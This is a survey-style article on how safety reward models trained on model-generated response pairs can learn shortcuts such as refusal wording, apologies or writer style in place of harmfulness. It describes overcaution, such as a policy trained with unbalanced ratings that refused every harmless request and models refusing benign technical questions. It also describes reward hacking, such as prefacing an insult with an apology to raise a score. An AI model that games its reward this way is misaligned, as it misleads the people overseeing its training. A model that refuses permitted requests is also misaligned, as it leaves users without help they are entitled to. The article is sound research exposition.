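# Shortcut learning in safety reward models trained on model-generated response pairs

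## How safety reward models are trained on generated pairs

A safety reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher when the response is safer. Developers use it to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns to score from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which the safer response is labelled "chosen" and the more harmful one "rejected".

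Language models usually write both responses in a pair, and increasingly a model or a fixed rule also assigns the label. A generated pair is one in which language models wrote both responses, regardless of how it was labelled. Generated pairs are easy to make in large numbers, but the two responses can differ in wording, tone or source as well as in harm. It is therefore unclear whether a reward model trained on them has learned harmfulness or only a feature that correlates with it.

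### A pair and its scores

Suppose a user asks for a few insulting messages to send to a colleague. One model answers: "I'm sorry, but I can't help you insult a colleague. If something has gone wrong between you, I can help you write to them about it." Another answers: "Sure! Try this one: 'I read your report twice, and I'd like both hours back.'" The example is mild, but *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) lists a similar request, for a negative message to a coworker, as a malicious instruction. A labeller would mark the refusal as chosen and the compliant answer as rejected.

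The reward model receives the request and the refusal as one text and the request and the insult as another, and it scores each separately. Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that turns the internal representation at the end of the text into a single number. The refusal has the better label because it contains no insult, but it also opens with an apology, offers an alternative and has no exclamation mark. Nothing in the input indicates which of these differences is the reason for the label.

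Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the usual training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first response is the better one:

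P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the refusal scores 1.2 and the insult −0.8, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and if they are equal, it is 0.69.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also flattens as the difference grows. Its slope with respect to the difference has size 1 − σ(difference), which is about 0.12 at a difference of 2 and less than 0.01 at a difference of 5. Once one feature of the text lets the model separate most pairs by a wide margin, further training on those pairs does little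 to teach it another.

The standard measure of a trained reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores and, like the training loss, does not show which feature of the text produced the ranking.

### From scores to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise its average score. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the policy near its starting point. The full objective is the average score r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved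 from those of a fixed reference model. For the colleague request, a policy that begins by writing insults will drift towards refusing if refusals score higher, but just as readily towards apologetic openings if the score tracks those instead.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but trains no separate reward model. It defines the reward as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly. Training on the colleague pair raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the insult, each measured against the reference model. Because DPO still learns a reward implicitly, experiments with it also provide evidence about reward models, though less directly than tests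 of a reward model's own scores.

### Reward models, guard models and model judges

Two other kinds of system also assess the safety of responses, and much of the available evidence comes from them.

| | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | A prompt and one response | A number that has meaning only beside other scores for the same prompt | Response pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss |
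| Guard model | A prompt, a response or both | A label, harmful or harmless, or a score for each type of harm | Single texts with labels |
| Model judge | Written instructions, a prompt and one or more responses | A verdict, such as the letter of the safer response | General training; the instructions supply the criterion |

OpenAI's moderation service, a guard model, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 11 categories, and Bianchi and colleagues used the highest score to measure how unsafe a response was. In practice, guard models, reward models and model judges overlap. Bianchi and colleagues also trained a scorer on conversations that hired workers had rated from 0 to 4 for harm. Like a reward model, it returns a number, but it learned from individual ratings rather than pairs. A model judge often supplies the labels used to train a reward model.

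### Ways of producing the pairs

Building a generated pair means choosing where the two responses come from and who or what decides which is better. Some methods settle both at once.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, sent the same request to one model twice, adding opposite instructions in parentheses just before the model's answer, such as "ethical response" and "unethical response". The researchers wrote 16 such pairs of notes for harmlessness and drew one pair at random each time. They automatically labeled the response generated with the good note as the chosen one, without having anyone read or judge it. They kept the two notes as alike as possible so that the responses would differ mainly in harm. They also cut many mentions of politeness from the notes because they noticed that starting most responses with "Sorry" or "Thank you" was otherwise an easy way to raise the reward.

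A label fixed in advance can be wrong, because a model told to be unethical may still give a harmless reply to the colleague request, and a model told to be ethical may insult the colleague. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and adds a step in which the model scores the finished responses. Yang and colleagues had already tried relabelling, and their 7-billion-parameter model was evidently better at writing contrasting responses than at judging which was more harmless. When it wrote and relabelled the pairs, GPT-4 judged the policy trained on the original labels more harmless than the one trained on the new labels in 86% of comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 55%.

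Their reward models did poorly on outside data. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, pairwise accuracy for harmlessness was 52.4% with the smaller generator and 55.9% with the larger. Yet the policy trained with the less accurate reward model beat the untuned model on harmlessness in 83% of GPT-4's comparisons. A reward model can evidently make a policy's answers safer in a judge's view while ranking human-labelled pairs barely better than chance.

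Critique and revision starts from a harmful draft. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model answer a provocative prompt, criticise its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. In the running example, the insult would be the draft, and the rewrite would decline and explain why. Anthropic used the rewrites only as examples for the policy to imitate. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used the same procedure to make pairs, with the rewrite as chosen and the draft as rejected. These labels depend on which response was written first, and Hugging Face noted that the critique sometimes failed to detect a harmful answer.

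The two responses can also come from different models, one with safety training and one without. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open model, on general instructions, and made safer versions by adding up to 2,000 safety examples to the training data. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers in those examples, and most were refusals. To evaluate the models, two of the researchers compared answers from the model without safety examples and the safer models side by side, without knowing which model had written which. A developer building training pairs could skip this comparison and mark every answer from the safer model as chosen.

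Dataset builders commonly label responses by their source alone when one model is stronger than the other. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, a general dataset, treats GPT-4's answers as chosen and those of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as rejected. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built safety pairs the same way from 10,000 prompts, using answers from GPT-4o or a larger open model as chosen and answers from the model they were about to train as rejected.

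In the remaining method, one model generates several responses under identical instructions and a separate model ranks them. Bai and colleagues made the preference data for Constitutional AI this way. The policy, already tuned on rewrites, produced two responses to each prompt, and a second model chose between them, labeled (A) and (B), using one of 16 principles. Its probabilities for the two letters became the label, so close calls got labels near 50/50. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. In a variant from Wang and colleagues, a reward model scores the samples, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. Both responses in a pair come from the same model and instructions, but they may be nearly equal in harm, and any bias in the ranking model passes into the labels.

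### Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI split the judgement of a response into short statements, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user, or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and written rules turn combinations of statements into ranks. For a prompt that calls for refusal, they generated four synthetic responses: an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. A flawed refusal might scold the user or wander off the subject.

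The researchers used about 6,700 prompts, each with four responses, to fit a very small model, a weighted sum of some 20 features. They added its output to the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. They fitted the weights with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), where R is the combined score. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it reaches exactly zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher. The labels come from the rules, as applied by the grading model. Some comparisons are between two refusals, so being a refusal is not enough for a response to be labeled better.

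The researchers' comparison experiment shows what can happen when a dataset lacks that balance. Annotators who knew the safety rules well sampled four model responses per prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. A policy trained using these ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers then added a stock refusal to the poor responses for every harmless prompt, and a second model no longer refused everything. The annotators were careful, and the problem was the set of responses they were given to rate.

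### Four public datasets

Most published tests draw on a few open datasets. One is Anthropic's HH-RLHF harmless-base, which has about 42,600 training pairs. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and compared two responses at each step. According to Wang and colleagues, a single 52-billion-parameter model wrote most of the responses.

BeaverTails, from a group at Peking University, contains answers generated by Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same group, also separates the two judgements, but its responses come from several Alpaca-derived models of different sizes.

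The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuardMix in 2024 as training and test data for a guard model. Its prompts and responses are labeled individually for harm and refusal. Because the responses include both refusals and compliant answers, others can build response pairs from them.

### Current practice

Lambert writes in *Lecture 7*, a 2026 survey of synthetic training data, that AI feedback has become the default source of preference labels. He estimates that one label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than one cent from a model. Developers now also have models write a separate list of criteria for each prompt and grade responses against it, a method related to OpenAI's rules. Leading laboratories still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

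They also favour responses from the policy itself or a close relative, since models write differently and a reward model works best on text like that in its training pairs. This is a reason to sample both responses from one model rather than from two. How much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI is unknown, according to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In his lecture, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic ones have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many thousands of pairs, but a reward model can learn a bias that points the same way in every pair.

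## What counts as a shortcut when the target is harmfulness

A reward model with a consistent bias can still rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly. To call the bias a shortcut, one has to say what the model should have learned instead, which is not obvious for harmfulness because refusing is often the safest answer. A reward model's preference for refusals may therefore be a mistake, a reasonable inference or what its developer asked for.

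### Artifacts, shortcuts and reward hacking

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. As an example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. For a reward model, pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset cannot reveal a shortcut of this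 kind.

The link between shape and position is an artifact because position predicts the label in that dataset but does not determine it. The shortcut is the network's reliance on position. A dataset can contain an artifact that a model never uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have taken the shortcut, because its design prevents it from sorting by position.

Reward hacking comes later, when a policy raises its score while doing worse by the true standard. In the colleague example, the artifact is that harmless responses tend to open with an apology and insults do not. The shortcut is that a reward model scores responses higher for the apology. Reward hacking would occur if a policy learned to write "I'm sorry to be blunt, but" and then insult the colleague.

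Researchers often treat reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues do so, giving the example of a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe reward hacking as "shortcut behaviors" of the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates a reward model's failure to generalise, which can happen even with correct labels, from the reward hacking that follows when a policy optimises the faulty reward. The distinction matters because these claims need different evidence. Counting words can show that a dataset contains an artifact, but showing that a reward model has learned a shortcut requires testing its scores, and showing reward hacking requires observing a trained policy's behaviour.

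A shortcut almost always makes reward hacking possible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, if every possible policy is allowed, the only exceptions are pairs in which both functions give the same ranking of policies or at least one function is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition that is closer to what developers observe, in which the reward correlates with the true standard on the starting policy's behaviour but the correlation breaks down under training.

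Whether it breaks down also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that a wrong score for a response has almost no effect if the starting policy hardly ever writes that response. Overrating apologetic insults would then do little damage to a policy that rarely produces them. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses, and scoring those responses too low steers it towards better ones. The proofs cover a simplified policy and a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that allowed for these effects usually tracked the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. These effects could be one reason why Yang and colleagues' reward models produced safer policies despite ranking human-labelled pairs barely better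 than chance.

### Two accounts of a spurious feature

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because a third factor produces both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it fails on new data (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it could do social harm (28%), or a human would not use it (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the developer wants from the model.

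Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict a text's label by itself, because the meaning lies in how the words combine. With two equally likely labels, the probability of either label given any one word should be 0.5. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In their example, the word "amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews, and a developer who only wants an accurate classifier can use that. But a competent reader would not decide on the word alone, because "amazing" also occurs in sarcasm and after "not".

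They model the origin of artifacts as selective rejection. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source and discards those that pair a certain word with the "wrong" label, with probability r. Among the remaining examples with that word, the favoured label then has a share of 1/(2 − r). If a process for generating responses lost half of the harmful ones that contained an apology, two-thirds of the apologetic responses left would be harmless. Collecting more data from the same process leaves this share unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

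z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

where n is the number of examples with the word and p̂ is the observed share with the favoured label. With a cutoff of z = 5, a word that occurs in 1,000 responses counts as an artifact above a share of 57.9%, and one that occurs in 10,000 responses above 52.5%. Even mild artifacts affected trained models. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, words with high z values shifted a model's predictions towards their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low values.

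Applied to safety, the rule implies that "I can't help with that" should not predict the label and, more oddly, that a slur should not either, since a slur can appear in a quotation that the response condemns. The rule is a sensible standard for a test set meant to show whether a reward model uses the whole response, but it doesn't help decide which of the many predictive words in a real dataset are dangerous to rely on.

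*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that a feature can be informative but causally irrelevant. Each sentence names a food, then has a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment.

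A word can also affect the correct label without predicting it on its own. If half the positive and half the negative sentences use "wasn't", neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, although changing either one reverses it. In Eisenstein's grammar, every word is uninformative only when all of these frequencies balance exactly, which almost never happens in real text. He proposes that researchers focus on features that predict the label but can be changed without changing the correct label. Data alone cannot identify these features, so someone who understands the task has to say what the label depends on.

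Both halves of the argument also apply to harmfulness. The words "I'm sorry, but" are like "pizza", because deleting them from the refusal to the colleague request makes it no more harmful. The word "never" in "never exceed the dose on the packet" is like the negation, because the advice becomes dangerous without it. If a dataset contained as many harmful responses with "never", such as "never tell your doctor what you took", as harmless ones, the word would pass Gardner and colleagues' test and still be essential to the meaning. Eisenstein's account suits safety better here, since a developer who made a reward model ignore every predictive word would also make it ignore some that make a response safe or unsafe.

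Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities that make the distinction applicable to individual cases. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without the label produces that label. An irrelevant feature, like the apology, is low on both. A feature like "never" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it together with its context. When the researchers removed features of this kind from a model's internal representation, performance dropped significantly. In testing, a reward model's ranking should stay the same when an irrelevant feature is deleted, but it may rightly change when a necessary one is deleted.

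### Hard cases

Suppose a model answers the colleague request with "I'm sorry, I can't write insults. If I could, I'd send: 'I read your report twice, and I'd like both hours back.'" This response contains both a refusal cue and an insult. Refusals usually leave out the forbidden content, so the opening is some evidence of harmlessness, but only to a reader who stops there. Mu and colleagues give a sample rule for raters that handles this case well. A short apology with a statement of inability gets the top mark of 7, each flaw, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the mark by one point, and a refusal that contains disallowed content gets 1. Under this rule, the apology is part of a perfect answer but cannot make up for harmful content.

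A model could also reply, "You could write: 'The report took me a while to get through. Could you put the conclusions first next time?'" This reply contains no refusal and no insult, and it helps the user more than declining would. The lack of a refusal cue is neither harmful in itself nor good evidence of harm. A reward model that gives the reply a lower score for lacking one is using refusal wording as a proxy for the absence of harmful content, and the two coincide only when the other response in the pair complies fully.

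Alarming words raise a similar difficulty, because they also appear in harmless responses. A history of how detectives solved a poisoning shares much of its vocabulary with instructions for committing one. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, accepts responses that describe violent crimes and rejects those that enable, encourage or endorse them. It also allows a fictional bank robber to encourage an accomplice, but does not allow the AI system itself to encourage a robbery. In these categories, vocabulary indicates the topic but is only weak evidence of harm. For child sexual exploitation, however, the benchmark rejects even descriptions of abuse, so the content that the words express is part of the harm.

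Disclaimers are harder to classify. *AILuminate* accepts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it comes with a warning that it may be unreliable or a suggestion to consult a professional, and instructs annotators not to judge accuracy. The disclaimer is therefore part of the label by definition, and advice about a dose passes or fails depending on whether it has a disclaimer, not whether the dose is correct. This is a questionable measure of harmfulness, since a warning lowers the risk only if the reader acts on it. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of models that answer information requests, comes closer to measuring harmfulness. Its rubric gives credit for a prominent, specific disclaimer where the response stands in for professional judgement, and for leaving one out where none is warranted. By that standard, rewarding every disclaimer is a shortcut, but a reward model that ignores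 all disclaimers misses a feature that is relevant to harmfulness.

Refusal can also do harm. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that failing to engage with someone who discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm can itself be a safety failure. The researchers gave eight models social-media posts containing such disclosures. Most models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini refused or deflected in 21% to 28% of cases, depending on the dataset. The models' most common fault was inattention to what the person had written.

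Telling the models what the posts expressed, or suppressing refusal by altering the models' internal activity, made them engage more but did not reliably reduce the risk in their responses, and sometimes increased it. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusal and risk. A model judge scored both outcomes with a rubric that counts inattention as a risk, so some of the link between refusal and risk may come from the scoring. Still, the case shows that the same cue can be evidence of a harmless response to one prompt and a harmful response to another.

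The wording of a refusal also matters. When a user requests methods of self-harm, Mu and colleagues asked for an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's feelings. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, classed 23% of refusals as bare, with no reason given, and 92% of those from GPT-4o. Most of the other refusals appealed to ethics, and few of any kind contained hedges or apologies. A reward model that relies on the word "sorry" to detect refusals would therefore miss many of them, and one that rewards the word everywhere would favour a style whose value depends on the user.

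These cases conflict with a common assumption in work on reward models. Ye and colleagues divide the features of a response into two groups that don't overlap: spurious features, such as length and tone, and features that carry the desired traits. They assume that the true reward depends only on the second group. But when a response is to a person in distress, its tone is part of what makes it safe.

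### From refusals to safe completions

Much of the disagreement comes from the label. A developer may use "safe" to mean that the model refused a request it should refuse, or to mean that the output does no harm. The two meanings sort the hard cases differently:

| Response | "Safe" means "refused" | "Safe" means "the output does no harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal followed by the insult | Safe, if the labeller looks only for a refusal | Unsafe |
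| Polite criticism of the report, with no refusal | Unsafe | Safe |
| History of a poisoning case | Unsafe, if the request looked suspicious | Safe |
| Medical advice with a fitting disclaimer | Unsafe, if the rules call for refusal | Safer than the same advice alone |
| Curt refusal to a person in distress | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

OpenAI moved from the narrower meaning towards the broader one in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that refusal training teaches a model to judge the request. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two wordings of the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

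Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the output. One reward model gives a safety score s, which is lower for more serious violations, and another gives a helpfulness score h. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the total reward is h × s. A helpful but clearly harmful answer gets zero, and so does a harmless but useless one. A refusal can still score well if it gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the colleague example, if both responses had s = 1, but the bare refusal had h = 0.1 and the polite criticism had h = 0.8 (invented figures), the criticism would get eight times the reward.

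The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training, and kept everything else the same. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

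An automatic grader, run on a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, also gave higher safety scores where the user's intent was unclear. Its helpfulness scores on malicious prompts rose by more than one point out of four, partly because the scale gives a hard refusal the lowest mark. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

The experiment compared policies and did not test whether either reward model relied on refusal cues. It does show that independent reviewers can judge a policy at least as safe overall when it refuses less flatly, so refusal wording is a poor definition of harmlessness. A reward model that scores refusals highly has taken a shortcut if its label is supposed to mean harmlessness, but not if the label means "refused". OpenAI's newer rules still keep some of the older meaning, since they require the model to decline when a user states a clear intent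 to do harm, even if it could otherwise give the information.

### Why training favours the cue

A developer who labels every pair correctly for harm can still end up with a reward model that follows the refusal cue. An invented example with two features shows why. In every pair, exactly one response contains a refusal cue, and that response is chosen in 98% of pairs. The model can also detect a sign of harm in one of the two responses, and the response without that sign is chosen in 80% of pairs. This figure is below 100% because harm is hard to recognise, not because any labels are wrong. The two features are independent given the label.

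Let the score be a weighted sum of the two features. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each weight equals the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right:

refusal cue: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89

no sign of harm: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39.

A safe answer with no cue and no sign of harm scores 1.39, and a harmful answer with both scores 3.89. In a comparison between them, the safe answer wins with probability σ(1.39 − 3.89), or about 8%.

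Giving the cue the larger weight is correct for the training data. The cue and the harm feature rank the responses differently in 212 of 1,000 pairs, and the cue is right in 196 of these and the harm feature in 16 (8%). Because the cue has the larger weight, it determines the ranking of every pair, and pairwise accuracy is 98% with or without the harm feature. On new pairs where the cue appears equally often in the safer and the more harmful response, accuracy falls to 50%, whereas the harm feature alone would have reached 80%.

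The flattening of the loss also slows learning of the harm feature. Before training, with all weights at zero, the average push on the harm feature's weight is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. Once the cue's weight reaches 3.89, the push drops to about 0.024, roughly a thirteenth as much. The harm feature still reaches its full weight if training runs long enough, but a developer who stops early may get a model that has barely learned it. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already associates a flash of light with food may fail to learn a second, equally reliable signal.

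Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, observed a similar sequence in policies during safety training. For about 40 steps, rewards rose quickly as the policy came to depend on the formatting template around the prompt. Refusals of harmless requests then kept increasing until about step 100, which the researchers attribute to sensitive words such as "exploit". After that, rewards were close to their maximum and the training signal had faded. Their explanation of the cause is heuristic and based on a simplified model.

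Real reward models use far more than two features. Three independent signs of harmlessness, each right 80% of the time, would together narrowly outweigh the cue when they agreed, giving the safe answer a 57% probability of winning. Real signs of harm overlap, however, so a third one usually adds less than the first. The composition of the pairs affects the cue's weight more directly. If chosen and rejected responses contained the cue equally often, its weight would be ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, and the harm feature would decide the ranking.

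## How generated pairs give their labels away

A reward model can rely on a cue that appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much such a cue reveals. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as an apology or a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses that have it and p_r the share of rejected ones. Someone who sorts pairs by this feature alone, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does, will be right with probability

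accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If 90% of chosen responses apologise and 10% of rejected ones do, sorting by apology alone gets 90% of pairs right. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for this accuracy assuming two models that write independently, but it holds for any set of pairs.

Comparing how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected responses across a whole dataset can also miss a cue. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of medical and legal questions. The model that writes the chosen responses uses lists for all the medical questions and none of the legal ones, and the model that writes the rejected responses does the reverse. Lists are then equally common in chosen and rejected responses, but anyone who knows the topic can use them to tell which response in each pair was chosen. A reward model can learn this rule too, because it receives the prompt as well as the response.

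### Instructions and favourite phrases

When a developer labels a response by the instruction that produced it, the response can contain traces of the instruction that reveal the label. Yang and colleagues gave one model opposite instructions. In one of their examples, a user wants to make an offensive claim about someone. The model called this "a bad idea for multiple reasons" under the good instruction, but under the bad one it wrote "By all means, please do" and added that nothing justified the claim. Ordinary harmful answers seldom include such an admission. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to detect this exaggerated style and miss harmful answers written in a more usual tone.

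Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the two instructions similar is often more important than making them differ strongly in harm. But similar instructions don't limit how the responses themselves differ. Critique and revision carries a similar risk, because the revision request states a principle, and words from that principle can end up in the revised response.

Researchers have measured this kind of leak most directly in natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), contradict it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral).

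To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. The workers therefore wrote each caption to fit a given label, as a model does when a developer asks it for an unethical response. The workers fell into habits, such as contradicting a caption by saying that somebody was asleep.

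In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) repeated SNLI's data collection with language models in place of crowdworkers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the original instructions and about 44,500 of the original captions, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. In a sample of 300 pairs from each model, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

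They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than guessing among three labels. BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned for the task, did far better, and its accuracy was higher on the models' sentences than on the crowdworkers':

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
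|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Much simpler classifiers also worked. One that used only which words were present reached 92% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports that ten words were enough for more than 60% accuracy on each model's sentences but barely helped on the crowdworkers'.

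Generated pairs give their labels away partly because a single model repeats the same phrases throughout a dataset, whereas the many writers in a crowd phrase things differently. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often.

The instructions probably also contributed. They included a worked example in which "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field. In Mistral's output, 83% of the hypotheses containing "sitting" and 91% of those containing "couch" were contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied from the example, although they did not test this by changing the example.

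The table also shows that different models produce some of the same artifacts. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses scored between 68% and 81% on another's, and the classifier trained on crowdworkers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on the crowdworkers' own. Testing a reward model on pairs from a new generator therefore removes only some of the artifacts. These accuracies do not carry over to response pairs, because harm is often visible in a response without its prompt.

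### Two writers in one pair

When the two responses come from different models and the source decides the label, a reward model can pick the right label for every pair just by recognising which model wrote each response. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is easy. Its classifier correctly identified which of five chat models had written a new text 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. With only two models to tell apart, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%.

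Even when both responses in a pair come from related models, their text can still reveal which model wrote which. Accuracy at telling apart two sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, ranged from 63% to 86%. Accuracy was 96.8% for a base model and its instruction-trained version. Safety training may leave equally clear traces, so pairing a model's answers from before and after that training could reveal most of the labels.

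The differences are also hard to remove. In a test with four open models, a classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. It stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. But a classifier could hardly distinguish responses that one model wrote under different sampling settings, with a best accuracy of 59.6% against 50% by chance. Sampling both responses from one model under one instruction is therefore the most direct way to keep a response's source from revealing its label.

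Safety-trained models refuse in a few fixed phrases, which often appear at the start of a response. Sun and colleagues found that they could use the first token, a word or part of a word, to identify the right chat model about half the time, although their prompts were general, not chosen to provoke refusals.

A recipe in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) shows how pairs can give their labels away even when one model writes both responses. The target model answers each prompt eight times, and a guard model labels each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers discard prompts whose answers all get the same label. From the rest, they pair the safe answer that a reward model scores highest with the unsafe answer that it scores lowest. The two answers in each pair differ in harm, at least according to the guard model's labels. But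 if most of the safe answers are refusals, refusal wording will still predict the label. Researchers can use the labels in WildGuardMix to count how often refusal and harmlessness coincide.

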